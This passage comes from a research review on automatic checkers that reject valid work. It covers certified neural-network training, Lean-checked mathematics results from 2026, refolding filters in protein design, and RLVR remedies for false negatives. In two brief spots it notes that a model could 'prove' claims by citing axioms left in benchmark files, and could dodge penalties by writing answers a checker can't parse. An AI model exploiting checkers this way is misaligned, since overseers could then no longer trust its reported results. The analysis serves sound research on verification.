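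The other reason is that some bounds depend on the weights in a very complicated way, which creates many places where training can get stuck. Jovanović and colleagues examined how the final bound varied with the weights in a network's first layer. With intervals, the bound was piecewise linear in those weights. With CROWN and DeepZ, it was a ratio of polynomials whose degree could reach 6M² in a network with three layers of weights and M neurons per layer, or 60,000 with 100 neurons per layer.

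The comparison alone can't establish the cause, because the five bounds differ in several ways at once. The paper also reports attempts to repair the faulty bounds, but fixing one property usually damaged another, and none of the repaired versions beat intervals.

Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, tested the explanation more directly. They kept the same bounds but averaged the loss over small random changes to the weights, which smooths out jumps and shallow dips. On CIFAR-10 with ε at 2/255, smoothing raised the certified accuracy of a small network trained with DeepPoly, a bound mathematically identical to CROWN, from 36.7% to 39.0%. It lowered the certified accuracy from interval training from 37.7% to 34.1%, so the tighter bound now did better. This is good evidence that the shape of the loss matters,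 but it isn't the whole explanation, because at 8/255 interval training without smoothing still did best, at 25.7% compared with 22.2% for smoothed DeepPoly.

The paradox has exceptions. De Bartolomeis and colleagues found that the tightest bound they tried gave the best results on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, though they measured error under attack instead of certified accuracy. They found the same on MNIST and CIFAR-10 when they limited the total change to an image instead of the change to each pixel.

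A developer therefore can't choose a checker for training just by measuring its false negatives on existing networks. The interval method would have ranked last by that measure in the experiment by Jovanović and colleagues.

### Limits on what the bounds can certify

Theorists have asked whether better training could ever remove this drawback. In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) prove a limit that holds even for three points on a line, with −2 and 2 in class B and 0 in class A. The small network that computes 1 − |x| is robust at all three points for every change smaller than 1, but interval arithmetic cannot prove this robustness for any ReLU network, whatever its size.

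The proof starts at the boundaries between the classes, −1 and 1, where a network that is robust for every change smaller than 1 must output exactly 0. Mirman and colleagues show that if a network gives the same output at two points, the range that the interval method calculates for some shorter stretch strictly between them includes that output. Here that output is 0, so the checker can't confirm class A on that stretch.

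Mirman and colleagues offer this limit as an explanation for the poor accuracy of certified networks, but it rules out only perfect certification. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier theorem that for any continuous function on a bounded region, some network approximates it with interval bounds as close to exact as one likes. So in the three-point example, there must be a network that intervals can certify for changes of up to 0.99. That network may be very large, and training may not find it, but the limit doesn't show that a ten-point loss in accuracy on photographs is unavoidable.

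Tighter bounds have limits too. Baader and colleagues prove that methods that bound each ReLU separately, such as the triangle method, cannot give exact bounds for every range of inputs on any network that computes the larger of two numbers. Methods that consider several neurons together can bound that function exactly. But Mao, Zhang and Vechev prove that if such a method can consider only a fixed fraction of the layers together, however close to all of them, its error can be arbitrarily large on some networks. They formalised their proofs in Lean.

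The errors arise because all these methods enclose the possible values in a convex shape, which contains the straight line between any two of its points. In one example, a layer can output the pairs (2, 0) and (0, 2) but never (1, 1), which lies halfway between them. The rest of the network adds up the two numbers' distances from 1. The true minimum of this sum is 1, but the convex shape includes (1, 1), where the sum is 0.

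Exact bounds become possible again if the developer rewrites the network, or if the checker divides the inputs into pieces and bounds each one separately. The rewriting that Mao, Zhang and Vechev use in their proof requires already knowing the exact bounds, so it isn't practical. Dividing the inputs is practical for small networks, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially.

### How far the results apply to language models

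Certified training acts on a whole network, whereas RLVR rewards or penalises individual answers. Each picture also has only one correct label, so these experiments measure lost correct answers and can't show whether variety among correct answers would shrink. The legibility tax is a closer parallel, but the studies that measured it didn't include a model comparable to the adversarially trained network, which has the desired property but isn't easy to check.

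The definition of robustness would also be less exact for language, because a developer would have to decide which rewordings of a question count as small changes and which alter the right answer. The calculations already take a lot of computing power for pictures. The main networks in these comparisons have up to about 17 million parameters, and De Bartolomeis and colleagues note that certified training of this kind doesn't scale to ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

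The paradox may not apply to RLVR, because it occurs when training follows the slope of the checker's bound, and RLVR uses only the checker's verdicts. One of the smoothing methods that Balauca and colleagues used also needs only the value of the loss, not its slope. With that method, the tightest of the main bounds they compared did better than intervals in all four settings. This is weak evidence, from small image classifiers, that reducing a checker's false negatives would help a language model trained on its verdicts.

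## Observation: mathematics and protein design under automatic checks

Mathematics and protein design already rely heavily on automatic checks. Mathematicians use Lean to confirm proofs written as code, and protein designers use software to predict whether a proposed protein will fold into the intended shape. If rejection narrows what AI systems produce, the output of both fields should be skewed towards work that is easy to check.

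### Counterexamples and constructions

Some mathematical results are much easier to check than others. The Jacobian conjecture, for example, is that a map defined by polynomials can always be reversed by other polynomials if the determinant of its matrix of partial derivatives is a nonzero constant. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample in three dimensions, found with Claude (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős*). Checking it takes only routine algebra to calculate the determinant and confirm that the map sends two different points to the same place. A proof that the conjecture was true could have run to hundreds of pages.

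If ease of checking steers AI systems, counterexamples and explicit constructions should make up a larger share of AI results than of human ones. The early record seemed to fit this prediction. In August, the mathematician Gowers (2026) observed in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that AI had settled the most famous problems almost entirely with counterexamples.

A larger count in December did not support this. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

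Counterexamples make up a quarter of the human results and a fifth of the AI results. If automatic checks had doubled the odds of a counterexample relative to a proof, the AI share would have been 40%, well above the observed fifth. The gap between a fifth and a quarter could easily be chance, though. If the count included 60 AI results, for example, a share of a fifth would be compatible with true rates from about 12% to 32%.

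The share also depends on what counts as a counterexample. Gowers shows that a statement's logical form doesn't determine this. Vinogradov's theorem, that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes, can be restated to say that a number with a certain property exists, yet nobody would call it a counterexample. In August, OpenAI announced the first non-sofic group, an algebraic structure that finite ones can't approximate in a certain sense. OpenAI's paper called the group a counterexample, but Gowers would call it an example, because few if any experts had strongly believed that no such group existed.

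Even a clear excess of counterexamples wouldn't have shown that checkers caused it. Gowers suggests that AI models have broad mathematical knowledge and work fast, so they do well on problems where the best method is to try many ideas until one works. Some searches for counterexamples are problems of this kind.

The prediction also fits some checkers better than others. A program that scores candidate objects can reward only constructions, whereas Lean accepts a proof that something always holds as readily as a counterexample. Lean could still influence which fields AI systems work in or how they write proofs, but djbinder's comparison doesn't measure either effect.

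### What a count of solved problems misses

A count of proofs doesn't show whether they use different methods. Most of the evidence on method is experts' impressions. Gowers reports that experts were often amazed at first, then realised that the approach wasn't very novel and that a suitable human could have found it with a small hint. Schneier (2026), in *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics*, similarly divides the results into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques.

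Others were more impressed. The mathematician Roman Sauer calls two of OpenAI's solutions "deeply creative" in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Both used a construction that Sauer had relied on in earlier work, although he thought the two problems could hardly be further apart. Sauer and Gowers may be describing the same ability, since applying a known technique to an unexpected problem can be creative without adding a new method.

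None of these reactions shows whether AI proofs are less varied than human ones. The experiment by He and colleagues gives some reason to expect that they are, because training with Lean mainly reinforced proofs that the model was already likely to write. Testing this in research mathematics would require several AI proofs and several human proofs of the same theorems, sorted by method.

A count of listed problems also leaves out results that nobody was looking for. In November, OpenAI published a proof about how quickly computers can multiply matrices. Readers noticed that one intermediate step was itself a major result, a lower bound on the size of circuits that detect whether a list contains a repeated item. According to Fakti.bg's *Модел на OpenAI реши 50-годишен проблем по информатика*, the field had been stuck on such bounds since the early 1970s. OpenAI had neither announced the bound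 nor formalised it separately.

Mathematicians also value work that doesn't answer an existing question, such as a useful definition or a good new conjecture. Lean can confirm that a definition makes sense, but not that it is worth having.

### How much a certification rule would have withheld

OpenAI's release of October 6, 2026 gives a rough idea of how many solutions a strict certification rule would exclude. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), the company's agents solved at least 372 of about 4,000 problems, and 127 of the solutions came with code that a computer could check. If OpenAI had released only those, it would have withheld solutions to 245 problems, or 66% of the 372.

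This is an upper limit on the correct solutions the rule would have rejected, since some of the 245 may be wrong. *New Math from OpenAI* (by the blogger thezvi, 2026) reports that OpenAI soon withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts, all from the group without Lean proofs. The number of certified results is also uncertain. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics* puts it at 300, perhaps because it counts manuscripts instead of problems. By that count, the rule would have withheld 58% of the manuscripts.

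Most of these rejections would have been missing verdicts, which OpenAI could later have resolved by formalising more proofs. But the release shows that Lean didn't determine which results the public saw, so the mix of problems solved in October is weak evidence about selection by Lean. Lean may still have influenced the model during training.

### Which fields the results come from

Many of the first AI results concerned problems from a website where the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists questions posed by Paul Erdős. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) explains that most of these problems are in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, which have proved easier for language models than other areas. Bloom told Physics World that AI seems to do much better at some types of mathematics than at others.

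However, a list made up mainly of combinatorics and number theory problems will produce results in those fields whatever AI is good at. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) offers a broader baseline, although language models ranked the problems. Only 34 of its problems are in combinatorics and discrete geometry, compared with 117 in number theory and arithmetic geometry and 73 in geometry and topology. The October release covered the whole range from algebra and geometry to probability and logic, and thezvi reports that it solved 90 of these 500 problems.

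To find out whether AI systems favour some fields, researchers would need to know how many problems each system attempted in each field. Adamczewski and Bloom describe announced successes as "a numerator without a denominator". OpenAI disclosed that it tried about 4,000 problems, but not which ones its agents failed to solve.

There is more direct evidence that certifiability affects which problems people give to AI. Quanta Magazine reports that a Google DeepMind team tried only the 353 open Erdős problems that someone had already written in formal logic, and solved nine. Bloom's site listed 652 open problems when the article appeared, so the team left out roughly half. Stanford mathematician Mohammed Abouzaid makes the broader complaint in Harvard Gazette's *When you do the math, humans still rule* (2026) that companies focus on results that automated systems can measure, and often recast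 research questions to suit their technology.

On Left to Solve, a website where volunteers direct AI agents at open problems, solutions count only if a proof checker accepts them. The site lists 57,410 problems, of which 1,939 (3.4%) have already been stated in Lean. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* reports that many of the solved problems came from an encyclopedia of integer sequences. There are thousands of conjectures about such sequences, and they are often easy to state formally. The certified solutions can therefore be heavily skewed towards these problems, even if djbinder's list of much-discussed problems shows no similar skew.

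### Certified before anyone could read it

The Riemann hypothesis is that all the points where a certain function equals zero, apart from some simple cases, lie on one line. A computer could have numerically confirmed a counterexample, which would have been a single zero off the line. Alpöge and Claude's 17-million-line proof instead establishes that no such zero exists. This counts against the idea that AI succeeds only where answers are quick to check. The hypothesis is also hard to dismiss as a problem chosen because it suited AI, since people had named it in advance as a milestone. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this point in a post quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

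Lean's community could certify the proof within a day because people had to understand only the Riemann hypothesis and the definitions it uses, not the argument. According to TecnoAndroid's *Ipotesi di Riemann, la dimostrazione con Claude passa i test Lean*, experts confirmed that the formal statement matched the accepted one and that the code proved exactly that statement. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo compiled 175,187 Lean modules and examined the axioms the theorems relied on. A separately written checker, nanoda, checked 1,484,729 declarations and found no errors.

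Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that others soon shortened the code to 300,000 lines and then to 76,000. Lean accepted both the original and a version about 220 times shorter, so passing its check doesn't indicate how readable the code is. Even 76,000 lines would fill about 1,900 pages at 40 lines a page, and shortening code can make it denser without making the ideas clearer.

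A referee who had to follow every step would have made the opposite mistake by giving no verdict on a correct proof. TecnoAndroid reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for the problem, still listed it as unsolved after the certification. It also reports that the mathematician James Maynard distinguished establishing that a theorem is true from explaining why.

Mathematicians are now doing that second job separately. Леви's *Математика с ИИ ускорилась* describes a project on Terence Tao's blog to turn the machine proof into text people can understand. This resembles Kim and Lee's division between a solver and a translator, except that here people translate an argument that Lean has already confirmed. Alpöge expects the proof to be "massively simplified", so an explanation of reasonable length may eventually be possible.

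A system that rewards proofs only for passing Lean's check does not reward clear writing. Wouter van Doorn, who works on Erdős problems with AI, told Quanta Magazine that the proofs he eventually writes are simpler, more general and easier to read than ChatGPT's versions. If fewer people rewrote proofs this way, readable proofs could become rarer even if Lean rejected none of them.

### What Lean's library covers

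Lean can check a proof only after someone has defined every object the proof mentions. Mathematicians collect these definitions, and proofs of basic facts about them, in a shared library called Mathlib. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes a project that added the theory of the Riemann zeta function and related functions to Mathlib, along with a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Anyone formalizing a proof in an area that Mathlib covers poorly must first write the missing definitions, and reviewers must then check that these match the intended mathematical concepts.

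Coverage also tends to grow where it is already good. Mathematicians at a workshop supported by the Simons Foundation completed a formal proof of the prime number theorem, which had been proved on paper in 1896. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that later researchers can reuse the definitions and intermediate results, so Lean becomes easier and faster to use as more people use it. If this attracts more work to the same fields, their advantage grows with each project. This resembles repeated selection, but it acts on the library instead of the model.

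Even a familiar idea can need extra work in Lean when it has more than one definition. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) gives the example of a perfect set, a term from the study of metric spaces. The designers of one set of test problems wrote their own definition because Mathlib had none. Mathlib later added one, and a newer version of the problems uses it. A mathematician working on paper can move freely between the two definitions, but in Lean someone must first prove that they are equivalent. Until then, Lean won't accept a proof written for one definition as a proof for the other.

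Gaps in the library make certification harder but not impossible. The Riemann proof uses long chains of theta lifts, an advanced tool from number theory, and Alpöge reports formalising the arguments without assumptions, so he and Claude must have supplied whatever the library lacked. The disadvantage of poorly covered fields should shrink as AI systems get better at writing Lean.

### Formal statements that reject sound work

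A sound proof can also fail because someone has translated the problem incorrectly. One of the test problems that Ammanamanchi and colleagues examined asks for the whole-number solutions of

x² + y² − 1 = 4xy.

With u = y − 2x, the solutions satisfy u + x√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, up to sign. The problem's source swapped u and x in this formula, and the Lean version repeated the mistake. For the solution x = 0, y = 1, we get u = 1, and the correct formula holds with n = 0. The swapped formula would require √3 to be a power of 2 + √3, which it isn't. The faulty statement therefore has no proof, so even a model that can solve the intended problem can't get a solution accepted.

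Other faults come from Lean's conventions. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. The statement a − b + b = a is therefore true for integers but false for natural numbers when b is larger than a. Division by zero also gives zero instead of an error.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic tests for such faults on five collections of Lean problems, in 13 released versions with about 10,000 statements in all. The tests produced 4,833 findings. Many are only warnings, such as one about a division without a guarantee that the divisor isn't zero. In 398 cases, the tests proved that something was wrong. The versions overlap, so the same fault can be counted more than once.

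Some of the proven faults allow false positives instead of causing rejection. In 199 cases, all from one collection, the file introduced a claim as an axiom, so a model could "prove" the claim by citing it. In 79 cases, the tests found a counterexample to the formal statement, which makes a proof impossible.

To measure the effect on scores, the researchers corrected 20 unprovable statements. Two small theorem-proving models had solved none of the originals. After the corrections, one solved three and the other solved two. These models lost few solutions to the faulty statements because they couldn't solve most of the corrected versions either. A stronger prover would lose more, up to all 20 if it could solve every corrected version.

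Some mistranslations make problems easier instead. When people repaired weakened statements in another collection, the tested models' scores fell. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also describe an AI system that settled one Erdős problem by proving a weaker version than Erdős had intended. The two kinds of fault can partly cancel out in an average score, so a plausible average doesn't show that the statements are sound.

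An impossible statement provides no learning signal in reinforcement learning, so it doesn't favour one method of proof over another. Impossible statements could still narrow the range of subjects a model learns if mistranslations are more common in some fields, but the audit reports faults by collection and type, not by field.

### The refolding filter in protein design

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape, and its function depends largely on that shape. Making and testing a new protein takes time and money, so designers first use software to discard proposals that seem unlikely to fold correctly. The usual procedure goes as follows:

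1. A generator proposes a backbone, meaning the path that the chain should follow in space.
2. Another model proposes several amino-acid sequences, often eight, that might fold into that backbone.
3. A structure-prediction model, such as AlphaFold 2 or ESMFold, predicts the shape of each sequence.
4. A program compares the predictions with the intended backbone and accepts the design if the best one is close enough.

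Designers usually measure closeness by the root-mean-square deviation. After aligning the two shapes, let dᵢ be the distance between the intended and predicted positions of amino acid i. For a chain of N amino acids, the deviation is

√[(d₁² + d₂² + … + d_N²) / N].

A common limit is 2 ångströms, or 0.2 nanometres. Because the formula squares the distances, one badly matched region can outweigh a good match everywhere else. Suppose 90 amino acids in a chain of 100 are each 0.5 ångströms from their intended positions, but the other ten, which form a loop, are each off by 8 ångströms. The deviation is 2.6 ångströms, so the design fails. If the loop had only five amino acids, the deviation would be 1.9 ångströms and the design would pass. Some loops have no single fixed shape, so a mismatch there doesn't necessarily mean the design is bad.

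The filter doesn't require a design to copy a known protein. In one example from *ProxelGen* (2025), a generator had to fill the outer shape of an existing protein. The generated structure matched that shape closely, but its similarity score to the original was only 0.36, and scores below about 0.5 usually indicate a different fold. The predicted structure was still within 0.94 ångströms of the intended one. One example can't show how often unfamiliar structures pass, and this structure may resemble some other natural protein.

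A valid backbone can fail for at least two reasons. The sequence model may not find a sequence that folds into it, or the prediction model may mispredict the structure of one that does. As with resampling answers, trying more sequences can make up for a few poor ones, but not for a prediction model that always mispredicts a certain kind of loop.

### Measuring what the filter loses

Laboratory tests of accepted designs reveal only the filter's false positives. To find its false negative rate, researchers would also have to make and test a random sample of rejected designs. That rate can be high even if few of the rejected designs would work. Suppose a filter accepts 100 of 1,000 designs, and 20 of those fold as intended. If 2% of the 900 rejected designs would also have folded, the filter has rejected 18 of 38 good designs, a false negative rate of 47%.

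Natural proteins allow an easier test, comparable to Xin's rewritten answers. If researchers have measured a protein's structure, they know that at least one sequence folds into its backbone. Running many such backbones through the filter would show what share of known shapes it rejects, and whether it rejects some kinds more than others. If the filter passed 80% of natural backbones made mostly of helices and 40% of those made mostly of strands, and passed designs at the same rates, it would double the ratio of helical to strand designs.

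Results on natural proteins might be too favourable, however, because prediction models learned from many of the same structures and may be less accurate on new designs.

### Shapes that generators undersample

Several studies have found that protein generators produce a narrower range of shapes than nature does. The main local structures in a protein are helices and flatter strands, joined by loops. *Out of Many, One* (2024) compared 1,035 structures from each of three generators, Genie 2, Chroma and RFDiffusion, with a sample from a large database of predicted natural structures. The generators generally underrepresented structures with strands and loops.

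*Protein FID* (2025) compared generated and natural proteins by the contacts between parts of the chain that lie close together after folding. Contacts within one helix or strand count as order zero, and those that link different local structures can have higher orders. Generated proteins were less complex than natural ones by this measure. They could also be described with fewer recurring building blocks, so their smaller parts were less varied too.

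A 2026 review, *Generative machine learning for protein design*, reports a similar finding from another study, SHAPES. All five generators tested there undersampled the range of observed structures, including complex loops and arrangements that natural proteins use for particular functions. Losing those arrangements could matter more than the loss of variety itself, because designers usually want a protein that performs a function.

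These findings are consistent with a filter that disfavors loops, but they don't show that a filter caused the shortage of loops. *Out of Many, One* examined what the generators produced, which a filter applied afterwards can't change. Selection could have affected the generators earlier if developers trained them on structures that a prediction model had rated as reliable. It could also affect them through tuning, because developers compare generators partly by how many designs pass. For instance, reducing the random noise during generation tends to raise the pass rate and make the designs more alike.

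*Out of Many, One* gives a simpler explanation, that helices are common in the training data. But a model that reproduced its data faithfully would generate the same share of helices, not a larger one. If the database sample resembles the training data, something else must be adding to the imbalance, such as the generator's settings or a tendency to overproduce common shapes.

### Causes that push the same way

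In both fields, the choice of problem, the training data and the checker's errors tend to favour the same kinds of output. An area of mathematics with a well-developed formal library has more problems ready for Lean, more Lean code for models to learn from and fewer definitions that someone still has to write and could get wrong. In protein design, a prediction model is likely to be least reliable on shapes that are rare in its training data, and a generator trained on similar data will seldom propose them. Each cause would produce a shortage of less favoured outputs on its own, so we can't tell from the shortage how much each contributes.

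Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems the same 68 open Erdős problems, with a budget of $300 for each, and required every answer to be a proof or disproof in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four systems solved none. Since Bloom chose the problems partly for their difficulty, the low scores don't show how many correct solutions the Lean requirement excluded. Running the same systems again and having experts judge proofs in ordinary language would measure this, because any additional correct solutions would be ones the systems could find but couldn't certify in Lean within the budget.

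## Trials of ways to keep valid answers that a check rejects

A developer who can't build a better checker can still recheck rejected answers, give each rejection less weight, or ask the generator for evidence that is easier to check. Each remedy can also let in wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi found that researchers have tested most such remedies against only one kind of error. Most trials also report only accuracy, which doesn't show whether the model again produces the kinds of valid answers it had stopped producing. A few report pass@k, which measures how many problems a model can still solve but not how many ways it can solve them.

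### Appeals and reweighting

Xu and colleagues had a small model, TinyV, recheck every answer that a matcher rejected. Cai and colleagues use the same model more sparingly, mainly to estimate how often the matcher is wrong. One training step goes as follows:

1. The matcher accepts or rejects each answer.
2. The program sends each rejected answer to TinyV with a probability of 10%.
3. It multiplies the number of rejections that TinyV overturns by ten, to estimate the number of false negatives in the batch.
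4. It divides that estimate by the sum of the estimate and the number of accepted answers. The result, averaged with those of earlier steps, is the estimated false negative rate, ρ̂₁.

Suppose the matcher accepts 500 answers and rejects 524, and TinyV rechecks 52 of the rejected ones and overturns 12. Scaling that up to all 524 gives about 120 false negatives, so the estimated false-negative rate is 120/620, or 19%.

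A "forward correction" replaces each answer's advantage with a weight:

- ρ̂₁ if the matcher accepts the answer
- ρ̂₁ − 1 if the matcher rejects it.

With a false negative rate of 0.2, accepted answers get a weight of +0.2 and rejected ones get −0.8. If errors are random, correct answers pass 80% of the time, so their average weight is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. Wrong answers have an average weight of −J, which is −0.7 if the matcher accepts a tenth of them. Training therefore has no direct effect on correct answers on average, but it makes wrong answers less likely, which leaves more probability for the other answers.

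The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests after training with a real matcher. In the middle column, the program accepted the answers whose rejections TinyV overturned but didn't reweight anything.

| Model | Matcher alone | With appeals | With appeals and correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.6% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 39.7% | 40.1% | 42.5% |
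| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 16.0% | 14.1% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.1% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

The full method gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over the matcher alone and added little computation, with 8,255 calls to TinyV in the first model's run. Appeals without the correction lowered accuracy on three of the four models, possibly because TinyV restored some wrong answers. The paper nonetheless describes these appeals as a modest improvement. On pass@8, the full method did better than the matcher on two models and slightly worse on the other two, so it didn't consistently help models solve more problems.

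It isn't clear that the estimated rate is what helps. The weight is the ordinary reward of 1 or 0 minus a constant, and in the basic theory, subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change the average update. Cai and colleagues acknowledge this and point to practical effects, such as small batches and GRPO's limits on each update. Their method also skips the usual division by the group's standard deviation, which could account for some of the gain. Accuracy hardly changed when they set the estimate to values between 0.1 and 0.3 for a true rate of 0.2. A run with a fixed guess and no appeals would show whether the estimate is worth making.

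### Errors that depend on the answer or the question

Cai and colleagues also tested checker errors that depend on an answer's format. Their artificial checker rejected 5% of correct answers in ordinary formats and 45% of those in riskier formats, such as decimals. It also accepted 20% of wrong answers. The model trained without correction averaged 20.4%, about the same as the untrained model, while the model trained with the forward correction averaged 31.2%.

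That is a large gain in accuracy, but it doesn't show that the trained models still gave answers as decimals. In the earlier 70:30 example, the checker accepts 95% of conventional correct answers and 50% of unconventional ones, for an overall false negative rate of 18.5%. The forward correction then gives accepted answers +0.185 and rejected ones −0.815. Conventional correct answers average +0.135 and unconventional ones −0.315, so the correction still favours the conventional answers. The gap of 0.45 equals the difference between the two acceptance rates, and adding the same constant to every reward can't change it. Cai and colleagues don't report how often their trained models used each format.

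The correction did much worse when errors depended on the question. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, half of which had wrong answer keys. They gave the correction the true error rates, which a developer wouldn't normally know. It still didn't consistently improve accuracy over ordinary GRPO, and it didn't improve pass@k at all. All five modified training methods they tried ended 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary training with correct keys.

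If a question's key is wrong, the matcher rejects every correct answer and accepts the wrong answer that matches the key. The false negative rate is 100% on those questions and zero on the others, so an average of 50% is wrong for both groups. With that average, the correction gives accepted answers +0.5 and rejected ones −0.5, so on a faulty question it always penalizes the correct answer and rewards the wrong one in the key. But in the format test by Cai and colleagues, even correct answers in the riskier formats passed more often than wrong ones (55% compared with 20%), so training still pushed the model toward correct answers.

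Wrong answer keys cause false positives as well as false negatives, so this test is harsher than one with a checker whose only errors are false negatives. The results support repairing the answer key. Zhu and Kang corrected 372 of 600 questions that ask a model to write a database query, with one researcher proposing each correction and another verifying it. Across five models, training on the corrected set gave accuracy 5.7 to 12.1 points higher than training on the original set. Applying the forward correction to the original set gave no consistent gain.

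### Treating a weak check as a vote

A developer can also let a check influence the result without deciding it. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, studied training without an answer key. The model answers each question 64 times, and answers that match the most common one earn the reward. This can reinforce a common mistake, so the researchers added a check. A small model turns each solution into a short program, and the check confirms the solution if the program's output matches the solution's final answer. A confirmed solution counts as several votes for its answer, while an unconfirmed one still counts as one.

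Suppose 40 of the 64 solutions reach the right answer by an argument that the small model can't turn into a working program, so the check confirms none of them. Four others share a wrong answer, and the check mistakenly confirms two of them. If the developer discards unconfirmed solutions, the wrong answer wins two votes to none. The right answer wins 40 to 12 if the developer instead gives each confirmed solution five votes and each unconfirmed one a single vote.

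The check in this trial was right about three quarters of the time, but it confirmed only 41% to 59% of correct solutions, depending on the model, and fewer than four in ten of the solutions it confirmed were correct. Even so, counting each confirmed solution as five votes raised one model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition from 15.8% to 20.8%. Other moderate weights also helped, but discarding unconfirmed solutions made results worse. A check can be too weak to help, though. With a verifier of only half a billion parameters, a small model's average accuracy fell from 15.7% to 14.3%.

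With 64 solutions per question, the check added 61% to the number of tokens used in training. But 16 solutions with the check gave better results than 64 without it, so the researchers could use fewer tokens overall. They report accuracy on the first attempt only. Each question has one correct final answer, so the trial can't show whether voting preserves different methods of reaching it.

### An "unconfirmed" verdict

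A training system could give a third verdict, "unconfirmed", to answers that the checker couldn't parse or didn't finish checking in time, instead of scoring them as wrong. These answers would receive neither reward nor penalty. The training program would leave them out of the update and calculate the group's average and standard deviation from the other answers.

The earlier group of 16 answers had four correct fractions, four correct decimals and eight wrong answers. If the checker can't parse decimals and has only two verdicts, each decimal gets an advantage of −0.58, the same as a wrong answer. With three verdicts, fractions get +1.41, wrong answers −0.71 and decimals zero. Under the idealised update rule that Liu analyses, fractions would then replace the wrong answers, while decimals would stay at a quarter of all answers. The decimals' share of correct answers would therefore fall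 from half to a quarter.

This third verdict gives a model an incentive to write answers the checker can't parse, because on hard questions that the model usually gets wrong, such answers avoid the penalty for a wrong answer. A developer could reduce this incentive by sending unconfirmed answers to a slower check, or by giving them a smaller penalty than wrong answers. The third verdict also can't help when the checker parses a correct answer but marks it incorrect. It would suit a checker like the one in Xin's audit, which gave no verdict on about an eighth of correct answers but made no mistakes on the rest.

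The most closely related trials concern answers that exceed a length limit. Developers can either penalise these answers or leave them out of training. Gupta and Joshi cite one study in which penalising them acted like random error in the reward. In another study, leaving them out helped when the limit was short but not when it was long.

### Learning only from rejections

A check of a necessary condition never rejects valid work, but it may accept a lot of invalid work. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* measured how much invalid work such checks accepted before training. When Qwen3-4B wrote programs for CodeContests, a set of competition problems, 21% of the programs that passed the public tests were wrong. On a set of logic puzzles with a checker for basic constraints, 73% of the accepted answers were wrong.

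The method therefore learns only from rejections. It makes rejected answers less likely, and this penalty weakens once an answer has become much rarer than it was in the original model. The training code also multiplies the penalty by the share of the group that passed. If four of 16 answers pass, the 12 rejected ones get a quarter of the full penalty, and if none pass, the question has no effect. Accepted answers get no direct reward, so training can't reinforce a wrong program just because it passed. The method also avoids a cause of narrowing that exists even with a perfect checker, which is that common correct answers get rewarded more often than rare ones.

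The table shows results for Qwen3-4B on CodeContests.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 41.2% | 51.1% |
| GRPO | 37.2% | 43.8% | 48.5% |
| Negative-only | 26.9% | 50.5% | 67.0% |

The negative-only model solved many more problems in 512 attempts, but its first-attempt score rose by less than two points, compared with 12 for GRPO. On LiveCodeBench, another programming set, it did slightly worse on the first attempt than the untrained model. A model can learn from rejections what to avoid, but not which of the remaining answers to prefer. A user who needs a single answer would be better off with GRPO. The wider range of answers helps only if something better than the public tests can pick a correct program out of the 512.

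Both methods in this comparison used the same tests, and neither lost valid answers to false negatives, so the difference comes from how they treat accepted answers. The result is good evidence that rewarding accepted answers narrows a model, but it doesn't show how to recover valid answers after a faulty rejection. Valid answers are also protected only if the tests check conditions that every valid answer must meet. A test that requires a particular function name, like some of those OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified, rejects working programs, and negative-only training would suppress them.

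When no such test is available, the method can use a language model that looks for specific errors. On a set of olympiad mathematics problems, 95.8% of the answers this judge rejected were wrong. Based on the published figures, it rejected only about 0.5% of valid answers. This rate was low because the judge rejected few answers overall, and it caught only 12.5% of the wrong ones.

### Certificates that let harder problems through

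A checker can accept a wider range of valid outputs if the generator supplies better evidence. Lai, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning*, tested this on models that write new problems to train other models. A rival method, R-Zero, has a solver attempt each new problem several times and uses the most common answer as the answer key. It excludes any problem whose key has no support among the solver's attempts, so it can discard valid problems that are too hard for the solver.

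Lai and colleagues instead require the problem-writing model to supply a solution along with each problem. For integrals, that solution works as a certificate. One generated problem asks for the integral of

(eˣ(2x + 1) − 1) / (2√x).

The answer is √x(eˣ − 1), plus a constant. Finding it takes some insight, but a program can confirm it by differentiating. The problem writer scores 0 for an invalid pair and 1 minus the solver's success rate for a valid one, so a harder problem scores higher only if the program has confirmed its solution.

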